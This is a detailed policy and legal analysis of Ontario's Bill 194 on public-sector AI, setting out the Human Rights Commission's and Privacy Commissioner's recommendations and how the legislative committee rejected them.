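# The Ontario Human Rights Commission and the Privacy Commissioner on Bill 194 and Public Sector AI

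## The two watchdogs and the bill of May 2024

Bill 194, formally the Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024, is Ontario's first statute on how public bodies may use artificial intelligence (AI). The provincial government tabled it on 13 May 2024, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Ontario introduces Bill 194*, and it became law on 25 November. Two provincial watchdogs, the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), had called for binding rules on the subject a year earlier. Both welcomed the bill but argued that it lacked human rights safeguards, binding rules in the statute itself and clear limits on use. The IPC also asked for oversight independent of the government. Their objections stemmed from each body's existing powers and from how much of the law the bill left for the cabinet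 to write later.

### What each body can order

The OHRC operates under Ontario's Human Rights Code (the Code), the provincial law against discrimination in services, housing, contracts, employment and membership of unions and professions. The Lieutenant Governor in Council (in practice, the provincial cabinet) appoints its members and fixes their terms. The OHRC sends an annual report to the Speaker of the Legislative Assembly, and must give the responsible minister a copy at least thirty days earlier. The Government of Ontario's *Human Rights Code* (1990) also empowers the OHRC to review any statute or regulation and make recommendations on provisions it considers inconsistent with the Code's intent. In its submission to the minister, *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector*, the Ontario Human Rights Commission relied on its broad mandate under the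 Code and on a memorandum of understanding with the Attorney General that gives it a part in developing government policy.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) may open an inquiry when it believes one is in the public interest. The people conducting the inquiry may demand documents, question witnesses and, without a warrant, enter premises other than homes. The OHRC cannot decide a discrimination claim or order a remedy; that power belongs to the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario. The OHRC's *The Human Rights System* describes three separate and independent parts: the OHRC works on the roots of discrimination, the Human Rights Legal Support Centre helps people who bring claims, and the Tribunal decides whether someone's rights were violated.

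A person who believes that a public body has discriminated against them normally has one year to apply to the Tribunal, which may order restitution, a change in future practice, or compensation, including for injury to dignity. The OHRC may bring its own application in the public interest or intervene in someone else's. When the OHRC brings its own application, the Tribunal can order steps to comply with the Code but not compensation. The Tribunal must also consider an approved OHRC policy whenever a party or intervenor asks it to.

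The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) is more independent of the government than the Ontario Human Rights Commission. The Legislative Assembly appoints the Commissioner, who reports to the Assembly and not to a minister. The office dates from 1987, according to the IPC's *Role and Mandate*. It oversees the province's access and privacy laws, resolves appeals over access to government records, investigates privacy complaints and comments on proposed legislation.

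Bill 194 enlarged the IPC's power to give orders. Under the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), the Commissioner may order a provincial institution to stop or change any handling of personal information that breaches the privacy rules, or to destroy what it collected. An equivalent power over municipal bodies begins only on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm WeirFoulds in *Bill 97 Explained* (2026). The new power covers only personal information. If a public body handles its data lawfully but its software still treats one group worse than another, the remedy lies with the Tribunal.

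### The Code's place above other laws

The Code binds the provincial government and its agencies, and it outranks other provincial legislation. Under section 47, if another Act or regulation purports to require or authorize discrimination, the Code "applies and prevails" unless that law specifically says otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada calls this status "quasi-constitutional", which the Ontario Human Rights Commission explains in *Code prevails over other laws* as meaning almost as important as the constitution. Bill 194 contains no clause exempting anything from the Code, so public bodies that use AI remain subject to it.

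The Code can apply to software that never mentions race or disability. Section 11 deals with what the Code calls constructive discrimination, where a neutral requirement or factor excludes or restricts a protected group. A scoring tool that relied on postal codes could qualify if it shut out one ethnic group. The public body would then have to show that the factor was reasonable and genuine, and that accommodating the group would cause undue hardship.

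The Code is less effective at preventing the harm, because it operates largely through claims, and people can bring a claim only if they know that something happened. Someone who was scored by a hidden system and has only a letter of refusal may have little evidence to take to the Tribunal before the one-year deadline. A law specific to AI could require disclosure and testing before anyone is harmed, which is roughly what the OHRC and the IPC wanted from the government.

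### The joint statement of May 2023

The province already had a policy on AI, the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Framework of 2021, but neither the framework nor the draft principles and guidelines that came with it had the force of law. The Law360 article *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says* lists the framework's three priorities as no AI in secret, AI use that Ontarians can trust, and AI that serves all Ontarians.

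On 25 May 2023 the two watchdogs announced that they would work together and urged the government to put guardrails on the public sector's use of AI. They praised the framework as a foundation, but said in the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023) that it was urgent to establish "a binding set of robust and granular rules".

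Their reasons drew on both mandates. AI systems often depend on huge volumes of personal information, which institutions may have collected unlawfully or may protect badly. The two bodies argued that removing identifying details from the data does not solve the problem, because a system can still perpetuate bias. This is probably the best argument for their acting together, since privacy law mainly covers information about identifiable people, while a discriminatory result is unlawful whatever data produced it. They also pointed to decisions that people cannot understand or challenge, the errors of generative AI, and the danger of failing to evaluate systems before and after adopting them.

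The European Union was then preparing its Artificial Intelligence Act, and the Canadian government had proposed its own AI law in Bill C-27, but neither would have covered Ontario's public sector. If the province wanted rules for its ministries, schools and hospitals, it would have to write them itself.

A spokesperson for the responsible minister replied that the government was developing a trustworthy AI framework, according to a news story that the privacy advocacy group FIPA reposted as *Ontario urged to develop guardrails on public sector use of AI*. After the statement, both bodies met with the ministry to advise on that framework, including its guidance to public servants on generative AI. By the time of Bill 194, they had developed their shared position into six principles. In January 2026 they published a joint set of principles for organizations to follow, which the Ontario Human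 Rights Commission announced in *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026).

### What the bill contains

Bill 194 has two schedules. Schedule 1 enacts the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA). Its first part lets the cabinet require public bodies to run cyber security programs and report incidents. Sections 5 to 8 cover AI. The last substantive part allows rules on how children's aid societies and school boards handle digital information about people under 18. Schedule 2 amends the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), which governs provincial institutions, to add privacy impact assessments, breach reporting and new review powers for the IPC. The bill does not amend the separate municipal privacy act, though EDSTA also covers municipal bodies.

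Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* defines an "artificial intelligence system" broadly, as any machine-based system that draws inferences from its input to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Chatbots and fraud-detection models both qualify. A program that only applies a fixed formula probably does not, because it infers nothing, but the cabinet may add other systems by regulation. A public body "uses" AI when it builds or buys a system, when a contractor develops one on its behalf, or when its staff use a publicly available tool.

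A "public sector entity" is an institution under FIPPA other than the Legislative Assembly, an institution under the municipal privacy act, a children's aid society, or a school board. The term covers ministries, provincial agencies, hospitals, universities, municipalities and police boards.

### How the AI duties take effect

These definitions set out whom the cabinet could regulate but impose no duties themselves. Section 5, the main AI provision, applies only to entities prescribed (specified) by regulation that use or intend to use an AI system in circumstances also prescribed by regulation. Suppose a city plans to rank applicants for subsidized housing with a predictive model. The city is a public sector entity and the model is an AI system, but section 5 requires nothing of the city until the cabinet makes a regulation that covers both the city and this kind of use. Section 7 lets the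 cabinet make such regulations but does not require it to, and sets no deadline.

Once a regulation covers the city, the city must give the public information about its use of the model. It must also develop and implement an accountability framework, which may have to assign roles to particular people and document how the model performs over time. The regulations determine what both duties require and may, for instance, list facts that the city need not publish or exempt it from publishing in specified circumstances.

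EDSTA leaves the content of risk management, conditions of use and prohibited uses entirely to regulations, and itself bans no use of AI. The city must take such steps "as may be prescribed" to manage risk, follow "any prescribed requirements", such as a limit on the purposes the model may serve, and avoid any use that the regulations prohibit. If a regulation only named the city and the housing program, the city would have no risk steps to take and no prohibited uses to avoid.

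Section 6 deals with human oversight and has its own list of prescribed entities and circumstances. A body on that list must disclose information about its use of an AI system and ensure that an individual oversees that use and provides further information about it. Unlike section 5, section 6 applies only to systems in use, not planned ones. It does not require that the overseer be able to reverse a decision, but the cabinet may regulate how the oversight works.

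Section 8 lets the minister alone set technical standards, by regulation, for bodies that the minister names. For cyber security and children's technology, the minister can also issue directives, which are faster because they bind public bodies without going through the ordinary process for regulations. The AI sections provide for no such directives, which favours openness in one respect. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario pointed out in the *Written Submission on Bill 194* (2024) that the government must publish regulations but need not publish directives under the Act.

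So no AI duty in EDSTA binds anyone until a regulation names the body and, under sections 5 and 6, the circumstances too.

### Breaches and conflicts

The closing sections limit the consequences of a breach, even after regulations exist. Under section 12, nothing in the Act establishes a private law duty of care, which a person must prove to win a negligence suit. A housing applicant whom the city's model had wrongly ranked last could not sue under EDSTA alone, though any duty arising from another source would still apply. Under section 13, failure to comply does not affect the validity of any decision, so EDSTA would not invalidate the refusal of housing even if the city had ignored every AI rule that applied to it. The Act also creates no offence or fine.

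Under section 14, if a provision of EDSTA or its regulations conflicts with any other Act or regulation, the other prevails. This prevents EDSTA from weakening privacy law or the Code. However, a regulation under an unrelated statute that required an automated tool would also override an EDSTA regulation banning it. If the tool discriminated, the Code would override the requirement to use it. Under section 15, a directive from the Management Board of Cabinet, the committee of ministers that sets the government's internal rules, prevails over a directive under EDSTA. Since EDSTA doesn't provide for AI directives, section 15 matters mostly for cyber security and children's technology.

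The applicant therefore has only the remedies that existed before Bill 194, mainly a claim at the Tribunal or a privacy complaint to the IPC.

### Why the government left the detail to regulation

The government presented the bill as a first step. In its news release, which Stephen Lecce MPP posted as *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online*, it promised to "lay the foundation for the ethical use of artificial intelligence in the public sector". In the accompanying backgrounder, which the Ontario Human Rights Commission quoted in its submission, the government said it was considering rules that would require organizations to tell people when they were interacting with AI, or that would guarantee a channel for human review of AI decisions. It chose not to write these rules into the bill.

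The case for that choice is that AI changes faster than statutes do. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario criticized the result, but attributed the decision to the technology still evolving and called the approach "understandable in a rapidly changing environment". The cabinet can amend a regulation without a new vote in the Assembly, and it can apply the rules to hospitals before school boards, or to one kind of use before another. On 22 October 2024, a member recalled hearing from the other side of the House that this was legislation "in flux and movement" (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, *43rd Parliament, 1st Session*, 2024). The member called the bill "largely a regulatory framework" and complained that the government regularly introduced such bills.

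This flexibility left public bodies uncertain about what they would have to do. The law firm Lerners, in *Bill 194, Part II*, told them to expect new obligations whose substance nobody could fully know until the regulations appeared. The argument from speed also justifies only part of what the bill left out. It is strong for testing standards or the format of a public notice, which may need revision with each generation of software. It is much weaker for whether a public body should ever use AI to predict who will commit a crime, because that depends on values that do not change with the software. The IPC made a similar distinction, accepting regulations for technical rules but asking the legislature to put the principles in the statute.

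## What the Human Rights Commission asked for

The OHRC put its case to the province twice in 2024. It sent a written submission to Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible for the bill, and on 14 November its Chief Commissioner, Patricia DeGuire, spoke to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy, which was studying the bill. The written submission is undated but probably comes from late May or early June. It cites a newspaper article of 18 May, and the OHRC's annual report, *Cultivating a Culture of Dignity and Respect* (2025), describes it as part of the public consultation. Comments were due by 11 June, according to the law firm Hicks Morley's *Ontario Introduces Legislation to Address Cyber Security in the Public Sector* (2024).

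Both times, the OHRC wanted human rights protections in the Act itself so that the cabinet could not leave them out. When a member asked DeGuire whether she supported the bill, she answered yes, "implementing human rights considerations", according to the committee transcript (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024).

### The cases behind the submission

Public bodies in other countries had already harmed people with AI, and the Ontario Human Rights Commission argued that the same could happen in Ontario.

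In Denmark, the government used an AI system to look for benefit fraud. Officials investigated some families repeatedly and suspended their benefits until each investigation ended. The OHRC, citing a 2023 article in *Wired*, reported that only 8 per cent of about 50,000 investigations, or roughly 4,000, led to any punishment. The evidence of discrimination comes from Danish human rights and privacy authorities, who, according to the OHRC, found that the system raised people's risk scores for attributes such as race, age and disability. The low punishment rate does not prove bias, since random checks might have caught even fewer people.

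The Dutch tax authority wrongly investigated 20,000 families for child benefit fraud and made about 10,000 of them repay tens of thousands of euros. Its algorithm singled people out for their ethnicity or dual nationality. Some families went bankrupt, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) took these details from a 2021 *Guardian* report. The published text of DeGuire's statement, *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024), adds that authorities reportedly placed more than a thousand children in foster care.

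The American case has the firmest source, a 2019 paper in *Science* titled *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Health care networks used software to score patients' medical risk. Hospitals had devoted fewer resources to Black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so the software wrongly scored the Black patients as healthier. Black patients therefore had to be much sicker than white patients to receive the same care. The software learned to treat the two groups differently from the hospitals' past conduct, without anyone having to program it to do so.

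Only one of the documented AI cases came from Ontario. The Peel District School Board, west of Toronto, used an AI system to screen applicants for teaching jobs. Ena Chadha, Suzanne Herbert and Shawn Richard, who reviewed the board for the provincial government in 2020, found that the system chose people who "mirrored previous successful hires". They concluded that it may have screened out qualified racialized candidates (people of colour). The OHRC did not say how many applicants were affected.

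The OHRC's other Ontario evidence concerned discrimination by people. Its inquiries had found Indigenous and Black children overrepresented in the child welfare system and anti-Black racism across school boards. Child welfare agencies in the United States already used software to predict which children were at risk, drawing on data about disability, poverty and family size. If an Ontario agency trained a similar system on its own records, it could learn the same pattern of overrepresentation. For most of the public sector, the OHRC was therefore predicting harm in Ontario from evidence of harm elsewhere. The prediction is reasonable, because the American health software shows how past discrimination can affect a score, and the OHRC's inquiries show that Ontario's records reflect such discrimination.

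### Human rights in the preamble and in risk management

The bill's preamble stated the government's belief that public bodies should use AI in a "responsible, transparent, accountable and secure manner" that benefits Ontarians while protecting privacy. It did not mention human rights. The OHRC's first recommendation was to add them, naming both the Code and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is the part of the constitution that protects people's rights against governments. Its main reason was that rights depend on one another, so a law that protected only privacy would not fully protect even that.

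The OHRC also made an economic argument. The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to which Canada and 46 other countries had committed, include human rights. DeGuire told the committee that similar laws would help Ontario attract investment, but neither her testimony nor the written submission included evidence for this.

A preamble can help a court interpret an Act, but it imposes no duties. More usefully, the OHRC wanted EDSTA to say that any risk management steps that regulations required under section 5(4) must include an assessment of the system's effects on rights under the Charter and the Code. A city that planned to rank housing applicants with a predictive model would then have to check beforehand whether the model put, for instance, disabled applicants at a disadvantage.

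Schedule 2 of the bill already set a precedent for such a duty by writing privacy impact assessments directly into FIPPA. The OHRC asked for less. Its amendment would have controlled what a regulation under section 5(4) contained, but the cabinet could still have decided never to make one. None of the OHRC's four recommendations included a deadline for regulations.

### The six principles

The second recommendation was to open EDSTA with a "Declaration of Principles", modelled on Ontario's police services statute of 2019, which lists the safeguarding of Charter and Code rights among its own principles. The OHRC defined the six principles as follows:

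- Valid and reliable: continuous testing shows that the system works accurately for as long as the organization uses it, and that it serves Ontario's diverse communities without discrimination.
- Safe: before using the system, the organization takes measures to make sure that it is safe, allowing for misuse and unintended results.
- Privacy protective: the organization follows privacy law, limits the personal data it collects and uses, and uses people's information only after they and their communities understand and consent.
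- Transparent: the organization publishes an account of how the system should work, with evidence of its reliability and safety, such as assessment results, incident logs and complaints.
- Accountable: the organization has internal rules and clear responsibilities for developing, using and reviewing the system, and gives the people it serves a way to request information and report problems.
- Human rights affirming: the organization builds compliance with human rights law into the system's design, prevents and remedies discrimination, and makes the benefits available to everyone.

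The OHRC wrote non-discrimination or the Code into every definition except the one on privacy. The submission mentions AI tools that are worse at telling cancerous moles from harmless ones on racialized patients and at detecting heart disease in women. Under the OHRC's definitions, a tool like that could have a good average score and still not count as valid.

The consent requirement is stricter than Ontario's privacy laws, which often let public bodies collect personal information without consent when they need it to run a program. A fraud investigator, for example, could not realistically ask suspects for permission. The reference to communities partly reflects the experience of Indigenous peoples, whose information governments have sometimes misused. A year later, the OHRC restated the principles for the federal government in *Informing Canada's renewed AI Strategy* (2025). It dropped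 the consent requirement and asked organizations to design systems with privacy in mind from the start.

Industry witnesses supported including the principles in the Act. At the hearing on 14 November, opposition member Chris Glover asked several witnesses whether the Act should include them. The Vector Institute, an AI research organization, and Technation, a technology industry association, said yes. So did the Council of Canadian Innovators, whose representative added that certainty about the rules helps companies innovate. The principles were easy to support because they are broad and do not rule out any product. When Glover asked about writing specific bans into the Act, a second Technation witness opposed the idea.

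### Explaining decisions

In its third recommendation, the OHRC asked for strong rules on explainability, meaning that people can find out how a system works in general and why it produced a particular result. It welcomed the government's idea of a guaranteed channel for human review but said reviewers need enough information to act on. For example, a child welfare worker who receives a family's risk score needs to know which facts went into it and how the system weighed them.

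The OHRC wanted the Act to require regulations on explainability that public bodies would have to meet before using a system. Each body would need a procedure for retrieving the information a human reviewer needs, or enough information for a person to do the task by hand and check the result. Anyone who used the service could ask how the system had used their personal information, including data on attributes such as race or disability, and get an answer.

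Public bodies would also have to keep the data long enough for people to exercise their rights. The OHRC gave the example of the one-year limit for applying to the Human Rights Tribunal. Public bodies would have to keep the data for at least a year, because someone might apply on the last day and need the records for a hearing months later.

Alfred Fung, a policy analyst at the OHRC, told the committee about an algorithm that Britain's National Health Service used to decide who would receive the next available liver. According to Fung, patients under 45 had practically no chance of a transplant because the algorithm predicted that they would live longer than older patients. The people running the system did not know this. A patient on the waiting list was able to look into it only because information about how the system worked was available.

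Explanations would protect public bodies as well. The OHRC warned that a vendor's system might achieve its goal in a way that would be unethical or forbidden for an employee. Vendors might also claim to have solved the problem of errors by having the system draw on the organization's own documents. A public body that cannot see how the system reaches its results has no good way to check such claims.

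A strict rule would exclude a great deal of software. Under the OHRC's transparency principle, an organization should understand how its system operates "in all situations", which nobody can do for the large language models behind today's chatbots. That may justify keeping a chatbot from deciding benefit claims, but it is a poor reason to stop a clerk from using one to tidy up a letter. The OHRC's recommendation did not distinguish between such uses. When Glover asked about the European Union's risk categories, which do, OHRC counsel Jagtaran Singh called them one possible route but said the OHRC was more concerned that the bill did not mention human rights at all.

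### Unlawful systems, bans and priority sectors

In its fourth recommendation, the OHRC asked the legislature to clarify the government's powers and obligations when a public body keeps using a system that is unreliable, unsafe or unlawful. EDSTA gives nobody an express power to make a particular body switch off a particular system. The OHRC suggested that the government might order a pause or impose stricter testing.

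The Commission's proposal would have filled a gap, but it left enforcement to the government, whose ministries run many of the systems in question. The OHRC did not request an enforcement role for itself or any other independent body. It did ask that public bodies disclose their use of AI and, as far as possible, the results of their impact assessments and other required tests. Journalists and advocates could then have found problems that a ministry preferred to ignore.

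The OHRC also argued that some uses of AI are so harmful to fundamental rights that only a complete ban is adequate. In its written submission, it noted that section 5(6) already allowed for prohibitions and pointed to the list in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, but it did not propose a list for Ontario, although the IPC did. In November DeGuire went further and told the committee that the bill itself must set clear no-go zones.

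McCarthy told the committee that the government would phase in the law, starting with school boards, hospitals and children's aid societies. The OHRC agreed that these should come early but wanted policing and social assistance added. The cabinet could already regulate both sectors under EDSTA, so the request was only about which bodies to regulate first.

For social assistance, the OHRC relied mainly on the Danish and Dutch cases. For policing, its main concern was software that uses past crime data to predict where crimes will happen. If police have patrolled a neighbourhood too heavily because of discrimination, they have recorded more offences there, and the software will send them back. Police departments in the United States had cancelled contracts for such software because its methods were flawed and it was unreliable. The OHRC also cited American police who got around local bans on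 facial recognition by asking forces elsewhere to run the searches. An Ontario regulation that covered only some police services could leave the same loophole.

The government's order of priorities is hard to justify if the aim is to prevent harm from AI, because people can lose their liberty or income through errors by police or benefits software. Schools and hospitals were obvious places to start on cyber security, since criminals had been attacking them.

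### What the Code leaves out

Brian Saunderson, a government member of the committee, raised the main objection to the OHRC's case, which was that the Code already prevails over other provincial laws, so EDSTA would be subject to it whether or not the Act mentioned human rights.

DeGuire replied that legislators had a positive obligation to consider the Code and should not leave people to assume that it applied. She also warned that courts assume the legislature did not intend what a law leaves out. That warning is mistaken about the Code, because under section 47 the Code applies even if EDSTA does not mention it. DeGuire told another member soon afterwards that all legislation must comply with the Code.

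Organizations test for what they have been told to look for. Fung said that without human rights on the list, the people checking a system like the British one would probably not have thought about age. The Code forbids discrimination, but it does not require a city to test its software before using it or to publish the results. These duties would apply before anyone had been harmed. DeGuire made the same point to Global News, citing the proverb about an ounce of prevention.

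The OHRC also argued that human rights principles in the Act would carry over into the regulations. This argument has a legal basis, because Canadian courts can strike down a regulation that is inconsistent with the purpose of its authorizing Act, although they first presume it is valid. The Code probably could not be used to challenge a regulation that set detailed rules for privacy and accuracy but required no test for discrimination, because such a regulation would not conflict with it. Omitting the test would be harder to defend if EDSTA listed human rights among its principles.

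A new preamble declaring principles would have achieved little on its own. It would have been subject to EDSTA's existing limits on lawsuits and on conflicts with other Acts. Denmark and the Netherlands already had laws against discrimination when their systems went wrong. Those cases support the Ontario Human Rights Commission's (OHRC) view that a general prohibition is not enough, but they also suggest that another general statement would not be enough either. The OHRC came close to saying so in 2025, when it wrote that "merely acknowledging the importance of human rights" would not change how developers and operators behave. By that standard, the requests for impact assessments, explanations and disclosure mattered more than the preamble.

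Glover argued that the Code's protection is less secure than Saunderson suggested, because the legislature can pass a law that applies despite the Code. Glover said the government had done so with Bill 28, a 2022 law on education workers. The chair ruled the question out of order. The argument would not have helped the OHRC much, since a later law could override a principle in EDSTA just as easily.

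That morning, Glover had asked McCarthy whether he would add a statement on human rights. McCarthy answered that the bill already built on the province's AI framework and on advice from the OHRC and the IPC. When Glover asked again, McCarthy said that "the bill speaks for itself". He did not explain what harm the addition would do. If the Code applied anyway, as Saunderson argued, mentioning it would have placed little burden on the government.

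### The impact assessment tool

In its written submission, the OHRC promised to publish by the end of 2024 a tool for assessing how AI affects human rights. It was developing the tool with the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body that, according to Law360, had criticized the bill as too brief. The two commissions released the tool on 5 November, nine days before DeGuire spoke to the committee. *LCO teams up with Ontario Human Rights Commission on AI impact assessment* (So, 2024) reported that it was the first such tool based specifically on Canadian human rights law.

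Any public or private organization can use the assessment, which has two parts. In Part A, an organization answers questions about how its system treats individuals and communities, and the answers place the system in one of several risk levels. Part B sets out ways to reduce the problems identified in Part A. The Law Commission cautioned that the tool is not legal advice and does not definitively establish whether a system breaks the law, according to Future of Good's *Tool to help AI developers ascertain potential human rights infringements*.

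Saunderson asked DeGuire whether it would help to build the tool into the regulations. She said it would, but that the OHRC would have to keep revising it as the technology changed. She saw this as another reason to put the principles in the Act, since they would last longer than any particular test.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission reported positive feedback from organizations adopting the tool in Ontario and elsewhere, but did not say how many there were. The only figure it gave was 3,518 social media views. The Law Commission later published a background paper on the assessment. The Law Times article on that paper, *Ontario Law Commission releases background on artificial intelligence human rights impact assessment*, describes EDSTA as one of the laws that require AI developers to assess and reduce harm and bias, but EDSTA contains no such requirement.

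## The Privacy Commissioner's proposals and what the legislature passed

Patricia Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner, agreed with the OHRC that the statute should contain principles and bans. She also wanted someone outside the government to check whether public bodies obeyed it. Her submission of 24 June 2024 made 28 recommendations, most of them with wording ready to insert in the bill. In her opening remarks on 14 November, published as *Standing Committee on Justice Policy of the Legislative Assembly Re Bill 194*, she urged members to concentrate on nine of them. The committee adopted none of the 28.

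The committee voted on the bill clause by clause on 21 November. Six government members took part, and for most of the day the only vote against them came from Chris Glover of the New Democratic Party (NDP), the official opposition. The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP057* (2024), the transcript of that sitting, records 32 proposed amendments. The government moved two and passed both. One updated the minister's title, and the other excluded the Assembly from EDSTA, a change that government member Brian Saunderson said would preserve the separation between legislature and executive. The NDP proposed the other 30. The committee defeated 27, Glover withdrew one, and the chair, Lorne Coe, ruled two out of order.

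The House had put the bill on a fixed timetable. Members had to file amendments by 19 November, four days after the hearings ended, and the committee then had to accept or reject each one as written. When government member Brian Riddell objected that publishing cyber security directives might help attackers, Glover asked whether the committee could reword the motion. The clerk said the timetable did not allow it.

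### Principles with legal force

The bill's preamble already endorsed "increased transparency and independent oversight". Kosseim, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, objected that a preamble lacks the force of law and that courts may interpret one inconsistently. Her first recommendation was to add a purpose clause, which is part of the body of an Act and guides courts and officials in interpreting the rest. Her proposed clause would have limited personal information to what was necessary and proportionate, required AI to meet the six principles, protected children's rights, and called for reviews of compliance "independently of government".

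A purpose clause guides how a law is interpreted but doesn't require a city to do anything specific. Kosseim therefore asked separately for the six principles to be binding rules for public bodies, with the technical detail in regulations. Her proposal would require a system to pass independent testing before a public body used it, and would let people choose a human decision-maker where appropriate. She also pointed to the federal government's proposed AI law, which had left most of its substance to regulations. The government changed its approach after heavy criticism.

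Government member Aris Babikian asked Kosseim whether such a fast-moving technology called for flexibility. She agreed that it did for regulations, according to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *JP054* (2024), but could not imagine a day when Ontarians would no longer want AI to be safe or accountable. She also argued that regulations need a basis in the statute. That argument is weak for banned uses, since EDSTA already lets the cabinet prohibit them, but stronger for independent oversight, which the AI sections never mention.

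The NDP rewrote Kosseim's purpose clause before moving it. Glover's amendment would have required the minister to develop a "governance framework" that respected privacy and human rights, required a risk assessment before a public body used AI, and provided for independent compliance reviews. It also covered election data, the storage of data in Ontario, and procurement that supported "Ontario creators". Riddell called it complicated and said that existing laws and guidelines already dealt with many of the concerns. His complaint about complexity was fair, because the NDP had turned a short statement of purpose into a long list of instructions. But the government could have filed Kosseim's simpler text itself, as she had invited it to do. The amendment lost 6–1.

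The OHRC's request to name human rights in the preamble never reached a vote. Early in the sitting, when Glover and fellow NDP member Kristyn Wong-Tam raised human rights, government members objected that the subject should be discussed with the preamble, which the committee would consider last. When Glover moved the preamble amendment, Coe ruled it out of order. After second reading, a committee may change a preamble only if other amendments make the change necessary, and the committee had already defeated every amendment that might have made it necessary.

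Saunderson, closing for the government, said that section 14 of EDSTA specifically required compliance with the Code. Section 14 does not name the Code, which prevails under its own terms.

### Levels of risk and banned uses

Kosseim wanted the Act to impose stricter rules on riskier systems, as the European Union's AI Act does. This would have eased a problem with the OHRC's proposals, which did not separate trivial uses from serious ones. Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of technology policy, told the committee to look at how seriously a system could affect someone's life and how hard the harm would be to undo. He gave bail decisions, child welfare and cuts to benefits as examples of high risk. The committee never voted on a system of risk levels.

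For some uses, Kosseim thought no safeguard would be enough. She asked for a list of bans in the Act, which regulations could extend, and offered four examples from Article 5 of the EU law:

- subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- social scores, based on behaviour or personality, that can lead to unfair treatment;
- facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
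- predictions that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits.

The last of these would not have addressed the OHRC's main concern about policing, because software that predicts where crimes will happen does not profile individuals.

Glover's amendment went well beyond the four examples. It began with a ban on "automated decision making", which Article 5 does not prohibit. Read literally, this ban would have stopped a ministry from letting an AI system approve a routine licence renewal. The amendment also banned classifying people by their behaviour or traits, but omitted the EU's condition that this could lead to unfair treatment. Riddell said the prohibitions were too restrictive and could limit innovation. That was a reasonable objection to these two bans, but Riddell did not explain why a public body might need to scrape faces from the internet, and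 the government offered no narrower list.

Coe cut off the debate when Glover began comparing predictive policing to a Tom Cruise film, and after a recess the amendment lost 6–1. Even if the amendment had passed, its bans would have bound nobody until the cabinet made a regulation, because Glover had placed them in section 5.

### Who would check compliance

EDSTA lets the cabinet and the minister write the rules and gives nobody outside the government the job of enforcing them. Kosseim called this a "self-governing model" and said Ontarians would not reasonably expect it for technology that affects their fundamental rights. Suppose a ministry uses AI to look for benefit fraud and ignores an EDSTA regulation on testing. The minister responsible for EDSTA could not impose a penalty. Even a conscientious minister would have reasons to keep the matter quiet, because raising it would mean finding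 fault with a cabinet colleague's ministry under rules that the same cabinet had made.

Kosseim told the committee that Quebec's privacy law, bills then before the federal and Alberta legislatures, and Ontario's own 2021 white paper on privacy all provided for an independent commissioner to oversee the use of personal information in automated decisions.

In its written submission, the OHRC did not ask for an independent overseer. The OHRC and the IPC also defined "accountable" differently. Both expected public bodies to assign clear responsibilities and give people a way to raise problems, but only the IPC's definition required review by an independent body with the power to enforce the principles. Glover said that the human rights commissioner had endorsed the NDP's governance framework, which included independent reviews. By Glover's own account, however, witnesses had been asked whether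 they supported a statement of principles.

Kosseim's proposed oversight clause was narrower than her argument for it. It would have given the Commissioner the powers "currently established" by Ontario's privacy laws over bodies under EDSTA. The IPC could then have investigated a city that unlawfully fed housing applicants' personal information into a model, but it was unclear whether it could have acted against a city that protected the data without ever writing the accountability framework EDSTA required. The purpose clause called for independent reviews of compliance with the whole Act, but it did not name a reviewer or grant any powers.

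The government treated the clause as a transfer of power. Riddell said that Schedule 1 already gave the IPC oversight and that more powers would reduce the government's flexibility. A week earlier, Kosseim had told the same committee that Schedule 1 "makes no reference to my office at all". Will Bouma, another government member, suggested that the Commissioner resign, win a seat and become the minister, so that whoever oversaw the law would answer to voters. Todd McCarthy, the minister, had made a similar point more gently on 14 November, saying that a minister is accountable to the Assembly.

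Accountability to voters is a good reason for ministers to write the rules, which Kosseim had not asked to do, but not for them to judge whether their own government has followed them. Wong-Tam pointed out that the Commissioner is an officer of the Assembly, like the Auditor General. Bouma replied that such officers should investigate and report but not have legislative power. Yet that afternoon the committee approved Schedule 2 of the same bill, which let the Commissioner issue binding orders to ministries about personal information.

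Roxana Sultan, representing the Vector Institute, warned that the IPC's new powers under Schedule 2 might discourage hospitals from sharing health data for AI research, even with identifying details removed. She gave no example. She suggested that the IPC work with Vector to define appropriate uses of data, and offered Vector as an independent evaluator of AI products for the public sector.

Glover asked for a recorded vote on the oversight clause a moment too late, so the transcript shows only that it lost.

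### Consultation, publication and whistleblowers

Because the bill left the cabinet to write most of the law through regulations, Kosseim asked for a duty to consult the public before making them, modelled on Ontario's health privacy law, and a duty to consult her office on rules affecting privacy or access to information. Without the second duty, the minister and the IPC could give a school board conflicting instructions about the same pupils' data. McCarthy promised to post draft regulations on the province's public registry and to involve the IPC, but the promise does not bind a later minister. Glover, who counted one use of "transparency" in the bill and 52 of "regulation", included both duties in the governance framework amendment, which failed.

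Separate amendments would have required the minister to consult the IPC before issuing directives and to publish the directives afterwards. Riddell argued that consultation could cause delay during a cyber attack. That is a real risk, but an emergency exception would have dealt with it. Neither amendment would have affected AI, because EDSTA does not allow directives on it.

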